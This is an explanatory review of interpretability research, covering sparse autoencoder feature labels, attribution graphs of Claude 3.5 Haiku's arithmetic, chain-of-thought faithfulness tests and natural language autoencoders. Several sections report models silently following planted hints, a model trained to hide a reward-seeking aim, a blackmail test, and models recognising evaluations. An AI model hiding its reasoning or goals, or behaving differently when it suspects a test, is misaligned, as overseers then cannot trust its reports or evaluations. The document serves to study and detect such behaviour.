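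Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found a similar gap for internal features. They gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it assigned a probability of 34.9% to "Turkish". They ranked internal features by how closely their firing was associated with the model's answers. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd raised it to 40.3%, so this feature had been making the right answer less likely.

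Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the results, but they also tested the idea across four combinations of models and autoencoders. They tried to predict whether removing an internal feature would raise or lower the model's output. Predictions based on the slope of the output, meaning how the output responds to tiny changes in the feature's activation, were right in 91–97% of cases where removal had an effect. Predictions based on how the feature's firing varied with the output were right in only 17–35%. The second method can score below 50% because it sometimes predicts no change.

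They also prove that observing a model on ordinary texts doesn't, in general, reveal what an intervention will do. Two models could behave identically on all those texts but respond differently when someone pushes their activations in a direction the texts never do. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attributions leads to similar advice to measure the slope or make the change and see what happens.

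### Labels based on weights and outputs

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) work out what internal features do by using weights, without collecting any texts. Each feature has one set of weights that determines when it fires and another that determines what it adds to the activation. To find which tokens a feature makes more likely, Liu and Deng combine the second set with the weights that the language model uses to score possible next tokens. For one feature of Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

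About a quarter of the internal features in two Gemma 2 models had a coherent group of top tokens like this. The exact share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose partly by inspecting examples. Other features affect attention in the next layer, and a list of output words would not describe what they do.

In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no internal features in the first layers had a coherent group of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. The pattern was roughly reversed for the tokens that activate the features. Labels based on inputs therefore suit many early features, and labels based on outputs suit many late ones.

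When an internal feature has a short list of output words, experiments that remove the feature seem to support the list. Liu and Deng removed 100 such features per layer, each on the text where it fired most strongly, and measured the change in the score of its top word. For comparison, they removed another feature that fired in the same place but had no coherent group of words. Removing the feature with the word list had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other feature. (As in the pneumonia model, one point changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.) This is strong evidence that the words are connected to what the feature does, although the effect may be smaller on texts where it fires weakly.

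A successful intervention can still be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case where researchers edited a direction that mixed two parts of an activation. One part tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit changed the model's answer through a route the model didn't normally use. An intervention that has no effect can also mislead, because another part of the model may do the same job as the feature that was removed.

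### Better labels and better tests

Researchers have several ways to improve labels. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate possible counterexamples, check them against the neuron and revise the label, which raised the scores. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) adds labels based on an internal feature's effect on the output. Combining these with labels based on inputs gave the best predictions of both what activates a feature and what it does.

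Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained a language model to label an internal feature from its direction alone, which avoids having to choose a collection of example texts. The model also worked for features it had not seen in training, but its labels need testing like any others. Other researchers have a language model describe a whole activation in free text, an approach that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses.

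Kim and colleagues give each internal feature three labels from different language models, score each label in three ways, and have experts review the results. In a trial with 16,384 features, three experts checked some by hand, and a program extended their judgements to the rest. The experts distinguished labels that missed a pattern, such as a shared topic or word ending, from features that had no clear pattern to describe. Rewriting the label can help only when there is a pattern to describe. Agreement among the three labels is useful evidence, but Kim and colleagues warn that the language models may share biases.

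Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label for an internal feature weakly supported if the only evidence is a selection of texts that activate the feature. They consider the evidence moderate if the label also predicts how the feature responds to new texts, and stronger if the label survives counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They require separate tests for the claim that a model uses the feature in its normal computation.

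By these standards, researchers have good evidence for some short labels, but they can't assume it for any given label. Even a well-labelled internal feature may not be the best way to control a model. In one comparison that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, researchers tried to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Editing the model's autoencoder features scored 42.3, while editing directions calculated straight from its activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

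Labels can also be more informative without becoming much longer. If the full-stop neuron does affect capital letters, its label could be "fires on full stops; makes a capital letter more likely". Researchers can test each half separately.

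## A language model's own account of how it added two numbers

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in 2024, for 36 + 59 in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Most people learn this method at school, and it does give 95. But the researchers had traced the calculation inside the model and found a different method.

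### Two paths to 95

One path in the model estimates the size of the sum. Internal features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path handles only the last digits. It works like a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which a 6 and a 9 give a number ending in 5. Both paths are needed to reach 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the same case in more detail and includes a path of medium precision.

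The paths in the trace run in parallel and meet only near the end, whereas the school method requires carrying the 1 before working out the tens digit.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing internal features. When they suppressed the ones for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. The features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, which is evidence against carrying, because carrying would make the tens depend on the ones. The answer 98 doesn't itself rule out carrying, since 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Suppressing the rough-size features likewise left the last-digit path intact. Suppressing the 9 fit the pattern less well, because the model answered 91 and adding 6 to itself would have given 92.

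The last-digit step also works outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for 6 + 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the model predicted the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The model's account is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the trace shows no carrying and no separate sum of the tens, so "I carried the 1" probably describes a step that didn't happen. "You can get 95 by carrying the 1" would have been true, because it justifies the answer without describing how the model computed it.

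### How the researchers traced the calculation

Ameisen and colleagues trained a substitute network to reproduce what the model's neurons contribute at each layer. As in a sparse autoencoder, most of its features are inactive on any given token. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

The substitute makes mistakes. For a smaller model, the best one chose the same next token as the original in only half of a set of test cases that left out the easiest predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original's. They also copy the original's attention. The outputs then match exactly, and the effect of one feature on a later one is simple to calculate:

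contribution of A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

Features contribute to the loan model's score in the same way. The sum of all contributions to B, including those from the corrections, determines whether B fires. In an attribution graph, the features are points and the contributions are arrows. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a program keeps only the most influential parts of the graph, and researchers group similar features by hand.

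### Checking a trace by intervention

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it on the original. In one example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have memorised the connection between the two cities, or it could have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved its capital. The graph showed both a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" and a path through "Texas".

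Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When the researchers then turned down the "Texas" features and turned on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

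The short description "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" passed a demanding test, though it leaves out the direct path. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* treats this experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because the researchers read the result from the original model and not the substitute. If the explanation had been wrong, "Sacramento" would probably not have appeared. However, the features that the researchers changed came from the substitute.

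### How far to trust the traces

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Their method also copies the original model's attention, so its graphs can't explain why the model attended to one token over another. When the model correctly picked option B, 1945, from three possible years for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer mainly to a feature that fires on text following "(B)", but didn't show how the model recognised the right year.

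Labels are another source of error, even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues tested every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that they had mislabelled several features when working from example texts. For example, they had thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5.

The most serious worry in the addition case is that the substitute may reach the same results by a different route. *Circuit Tracing* reports that interventions have similar effects in the two networks one layer later, but the differences grow over further layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied this type of substitute on a small artificial model whose workings were known. The substitute turned a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step calculations. In principle, a distortion like this could make carrying look like two parallel paths.

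This seems unlikely here, because the interventions changed the original model's answers and other researchers found similar methods without using the substitute. According to Ameisen and colleagues, one team studied individual neurons in language models and found rough rules about size and last digits. Another team found that models represent both a number's size and its remainders, and combine them much as the "clock" networks do for modular addition. The details of the trace may be wrong, but these results give good reason to doubt that the model carried the 1.

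### Learning to add and learning to explain

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which mostly used the school method. It learned to add because training kept any change to the weights that made its predictions more accurate. Matching the explanation to the calculation would not have helped it predict what a person would write about 36 + 59.

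People also give reasons that don't match the causes of their behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked passers-by in a shop to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. In other experiments, outsiders who read only a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain themselves using common beliefs about what causes such behaviour, and are right only when those beliefs happen to be right. Claude's reply fits this conclusion well, since someone who had never seen inside the model would have given the same account.

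Critics objected that the experiments asked people to report something they could not observe. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that an effect that appears only when researchers compare many people may be invisible to any one of them. A shopper who compared the pairs from left to right and kept the last might describe the comparison accurately without knowing that position mattered. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that people are much more reliable when they think aloud during a task than when they are asked later why they did something. Claude explained its sum only afterwards, so its mistake is weak evidence about what a model writes while still working on a problem.

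### When a hint changes the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. Researchers often test it by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

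Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models routinely followed such cues without mentioning them. Later experiments included reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. Chua and Evans (2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young (2026) tested 12 models that anyone can download in *Lie to Me*.

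| Experiment | Model | How often it mentioned a hint it had followed |
|---|---|---|
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Yanda Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
| Chua and Evans | DeepSeek's ordinary model | 7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |

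The three rates for DeepSeek-R1 differ widely, so none of them is a fixed property of the model. Young used more explicit hints than Chen's team and probably a looser definition of a mention. Even on the same 10,276 cases, two ways of judging the texts gave averages of 69.7% and 82.6%. One model ranked seventh out of 12 by the first method and top by the second.

Models mentioned the hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. In a rough count of keywords, 87.5% of chains of thought referred to the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but a brief answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

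Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be true in what it does say. They took chains of thought that failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so some of the written reasoning had affected the result. They also had models answer each question many times, and one model mentioned the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts for nearly 90% of questions. Extra attempts made little difference for two less conversational kinds of hint.

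An omission isn't a false statement, but the repeated attempts are weaker evidence than they seem. If a model mentioned the hint in only 15% of its texts, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it is about 93% (1 − 0.85¹⁶). A user normally sees one text. If it argues for option C from the facts of the question, the user will wrongly expect the model to choose C even without the professor's remark.

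Chains of thought can also be unfaithful without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", so the arguments they wrote cannot fully explain their answers.

### When the model needs the written steps

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before producing each token. To do more, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the written text, so in these cases the text is part of the calculation.

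METR, an organisation that tests AI models, looked for exceptions in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It chose maths problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts and added a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues were puzzles that the model couldn't solve without writing out its reasoning. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue.

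This is strong evidence that the steps appear in the text, but the model may still misstate where they came from. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as showing the steps, although a reader would be wrong about why the model took them. When METR instead required models to acknowledge using a clue, they often failed to do so, even with difficult clues.

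Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, found a similar pattern in 11 models, including recent ones. When hints stated an answer directly, every model followed some of them without mentioning them. The rate of this silent following ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, after subtracting how often the model chose that answer anyway, and was highest for GPT-5.5. They also tried hints that needed working out, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C. With these hints, silent following dropped to at most 5 points, and models that used the hint wrote out the calculation.

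Which tasks need writing depends on the model. Most of the 11 models had to write out their steps to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. So as models improve, the text may constrain them on fewer tasks. Dhoot and Hao found that models usually wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to, but nothing forces them to keep doing so. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so some written steps contribute nothing to the answer.

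Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning matched its computation in one problem but not in another. When it needed the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it computed the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it did. The other problem asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model couldn't compute this cosine. The trace showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing the user's suggestion. The cosine changed to match every time, but the square root stayed correct.

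### Reports that match the inside of the model

Some experiments suggest that language models can describe part of their own processing. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4o to choose between options such as flats or holidays, using randomly generated weights for attributes such as natural light and quiet. The training examples contained the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the models how much each attribute mattered, the answers tracked the weights behind their choices. Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have copied them from what people usually say about flats. Training the models to give such reports made the reports more accurate, including for choices not covered in that training.

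In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report their own internal states. He added a direction representing a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. In the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing. The model could not have read the concept in the conversation, because no text mentioned it. But it missed the concept about 80% of the time, so its failure to report one was poor evidence that the concept was absent.

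## English descriptions of a language model's internal states

Asking a language model about its internal state works only some of the time. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, failed to notice some concepts in its internal state. Researchers can instead train a separate copy of the model to describe the original's activations in English. Anthropic published a method for this, called a natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that learns to convert its input into a compact code and then rebuild the input from it. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a few short paragraphs of English, so nobody has to label it afterwards, as they do with a sparse autoencoder.

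### From an activation to a text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use three copies of the same language model:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The verbalizer receives h in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a description.
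3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts the verbalizer and the reconstructor to bring ĥ closer to h. The target model stays as it was.

The error that training reduces is

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the two lists. The reconstructor can learn by moving each number slightly towards the right value. Words can't move slightly, so the verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of one activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors.

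The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. In the loan model, the refused applicant's activation was (70, −55) and the average applicant's was (100, −20). The squared distance between them is 30² + 35² = 2,125. If someone reads "lowish income, rather high card debt" and guesses (80, −35), the squared error is 10² + 20² = 500, and the score for this one applicant is 1 − 500 ÷ 2,125, or about 0.76.

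Anthropic's autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, which means their squared error was 20% to 40% of what guessing the average would give. The square roots of those figures show that the typical distance between the rebuilt activation and the real one was 45% to 63% of the distance with no description. This is a much looser match than the round-trip test for formulas required, which was a gap of at most 2% of the output's standard deviation.

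### Why the text stays readable

The loss doesn't require the description to be true or even in English. Training could produce a code that only the verbalizer and reconstructor can use, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by preparing both copies before the main training. Claude Opus 4.5 read many snippets of text and listed what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This preparation alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, they also penalized the verbalizer for choosing words that it would have been unlikely to choose just after the preparation.

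The researchers checked for a private code by paraphrasing finished descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But the verbalizer began by imitating another model's guesses about what the target model was thinking, which were based on the text rather than the activations.

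### A rhyme and some faulty training data

Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" by ending the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor produce an activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference between the two to the model's real activation. This worked about half the time. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation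 with one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, although a similar replacement worked consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model wrote any of it. In one conversation, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

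The descriptions also helped explain why the model sometimes ignored its tools' output. Researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged a calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

### Invented details

The description of the rabbit couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses this as its example of a hallucination. Another description, of a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

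Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions were right more often about a text's themes than about names and quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. False claims were common and did not become rarer during training, though they were usually related to the text.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common unsupported claims are in descriptions from four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that the target model had read. Depending on the autoencoder, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims, and these claims took up more than half of the words. "Unsupported" includes anything the text neither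 states nor implies, so some of these claims may be reasonable guesses.

Yet the same descriptions were informative. A language model given only a description picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. One of Lek and colleagues' examples shows how both results can be true. The source text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveys that someone's real name has just appeared, but gives that name as Kristopher Ellis and, a few words later, as Tracy Ellzell.

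### Identifying an activation without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that such errors follow from how the method scores a description. The description has to let the reconstructor identify the activation, and a text can identify something while being wrong about it. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick him out but be mistaken about what he did.

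Their main example is a description with two parts. The first lists words that trigger the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is a claim that the model is trying to soften bad news. The first part may be all the reconstructor needs. If so, the score would stay the same if the second part were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. But most readers would care about the second part, because it seems to explain what the model is doing.

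Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some sign that the score responds to truth. Deleting a true claim from a description raised the error more than deleting a false one, although the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting a false but related claim also raised the error more than deleting an unrelated one. A score that rewards claims for being close to the subject would produce both results, because true claims are usually the closest. All of these claims were about the text, and nobody tested claims about what the model was doing with it.

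#### One false claim

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much less accurately an activation is rebuilt when its description contains a false claim. The experiment used real conversations between people and chatbots and one publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Another language model changed a single claim in each description, such as turning a user's question about trademark law into one about copyright, and left the rest the same. Denamganaï then measured the angle between the rebuilt activation and the real one, where 0° means they point in the same direction. With the original descriptions, the angle was already about 22°.

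| Text given to the reconstructor | Average increase in the error |
|---|---|
| The description with one claim falsified | 0.06° |
| The description in slightly different words, with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| The description of a different activation | 23.86° |

Harmless rewording lowered a description's score about thirty times as much as a false claim did. Denamganaï compared each activation's correct description with descriptions of other activations, and the correct one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, which is too close to 50% to rule out chance with 35 conversations.

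The experiment treats the original descriptions as true, but Lek and colleagues counted 93% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model as unsupported by the text. Some of Denamganaï's comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, with no true one for a test to identify, so the 60.2% could be too pessimistic. But the angles still show that changing one important word barely affects the score.

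In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) also changed claims one at a time, testing 1,517 claims in descriptions from a released Qwen autoencoder. The reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of them. The true share is probably higher, because the method missed most of the topics known to be in the activations.

#### High scores from false or empty text

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced the summaries used to prepare an autoencoder with implausible statements. After the main training, a judge still found 99.3% of the autoencoder's claims implausible, but the autoencoder rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Denamganaï gives the fraction of variance explained as 0.68 for the altered autoencoder and 0.70 for the ordinary one. The judge also found only 7.6% of the ordinary autoencoder's claims plausible.

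A description can also score well by quoting the text that the target model read. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of that text, without a description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, which is within the range of Anthropic's autoencoders. Those 12 tokens are accurate, but a reader can't learn anything about the model from them that isn't already available from the prompt.

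An FVE of 0.7 is therefore poor evidence for any particular sentence in a description. The experiments with edited descriptions are better evidence, because they changed the model's behaviour and did not rely on the score. In one, Opus 4.6 had a hidden instruction that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation, and the model gave odd numbers more often. This edit did not contain the answer, unlike the couplet edit, which included the word "mouse".

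Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers. They are right that the experiment can't show which. It does support the weaker claim that the activation carried information about the reward and that this information affected the answer. Even this result is fragile, since the researchers could not reliably reproduce the original behaviour in the public version of the model.

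### Training for more accurate descriptions

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and this one points east. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west cancel out when averaged, so the reconstructor's best estimate is no better than it would be without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

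Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the real activation could be north or east. "East or west" now settles the question, so the verbalizer gets a reward for it. Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of autoencoder on three open models:

| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard method | The same, Flow-NLA | Questions about the text answered correctly from the description, standard method | The same, Flow-NLA |
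|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The descriptions became more accurate without becoming less informative. But even in the best case, most claims had no support, and the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check claims against the text.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. During training, small linear readouts learn to recover chosen facts from the model's activations, and the model learns to keep those facts easy to recover. An auditor can later fit a new readout, called a probe, and compare its output with the description. Dingeto tried this on Pythia-160M, a very small language model, where the chosen facts were which words had recently appeared in the text. The share of true statements about these words rose from 6% to 44%. The probe separated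 true claims from false ones with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.82 for a model without the extra training. With inserted lies chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still scored 0.95, while the ordinary model's probe did no better than chance.

This is a real check because the probe never reads the description. But it covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and developers can't add it to a finished model without further training. Anyone with the prompt could also check which words the prompt contained. Dingeto points out that the probe shows what an activation stores, not what the model uses, and in this case changing the stored content barely affected the model's behaviour. A claim that the model is softening bad news would need a different test.

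### What longer training does

Bazzani and Mossing built tests closer to the work of someone investigating a model. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked whether descriptions of its activations could reveal:

- facts about a text's author or period that the model had picked up but could not report well
- whether a wrong answer came from a misleading hint
- whether the model had made up a result after a tool broke

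In the first test, the researchers asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. They knew the right answers, so the result is good evidence that the descriptions contain true information that is hard to get by asking the model. The advantage may shrink as models improve, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

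The researchers then gave the verbalizer activations from many layers, along with a summary of those at earlier tokens. In a short final phase of training, a language model also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Together, these changes improved most results, including the accuracy of claims about the text. Supervising the claims throughout training worked less well because the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced an event for a university's Korean language programme, with Cornell gift cards as the prize. The standard autoencoder invented connections to Berkeley and Loyola. The one supervised from the start described a "likely university setting", which was true but not very informative.

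All the scores Bazzani and Mossing tracked rose quickly during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the verbalizer kept getting better at revealing secret words that researchers had trained into the model. It got worse at recognising a book's period and naming the method behind a maths answer, even though the reconstructions were still improving. They suggest that this information may contribute too little to the reconstruction, so the verbalizer replaces it with something that contributes more. A developer who trains until the FVE stops rising could therefore end up with a less useful tool.

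Scores on the test with misleading hints did not improve after the first 100 rounds or with any of the changes. The test requires working out what the model would have answered without the hint, and a single activation may not contain that information. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result from *Would this change your answer?*, where descriptions of activations did not help predict whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Readers who want to know why a model gave an answer often want to know whether it would have answered differently if the prompt had been different.

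### Hypotheses and evidence

Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by other means. They are clearly useful when read this way. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed its training would score highly, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this aim. An AI auditor without access to the training data found the aim in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use the descriptions, and in less than 3% with other tools. Most attempts failed, but a wrong hypothesis does little harm when someone can check it, as researchers could in the Russian case by searching the training data.

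The claims that safety researchers most want to make are the hardest to check. In a simulated test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model declined and its written reasoning did not mention a test. One description nevertheless read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of such suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The signs usually became rarer when researchers made the test prompts more realistic. They also became more common when researchers pushed the model's activations toward suspicion, and rarer when researchers pushed them away from it.

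These results are good evidence that something in the activations distinguishes tests from ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it may not be a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks would give the same results. The percentages are also poor estimates of how often the model is suspicious, because the researchers described only 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any one description showed suspicion. In the blackmail test, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model's own written reasoning did, so a model may suspect something even when none of the descriptions show it.

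Šekrst and Geld propose a quick first check for any claim about what a state does. The researcher edits the claim and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activations are the same, the score gives the claim no support. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation, as with the rabbit, and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. For the blackmail test, the researcher could change "constructed" to "real" and see whether the model acts differently. To distinguish suspicion of a test from recognition that a prompt is artificial, researchers would also need prompts that look artificial but are obviously not tests, such as a user's clumsy short story.
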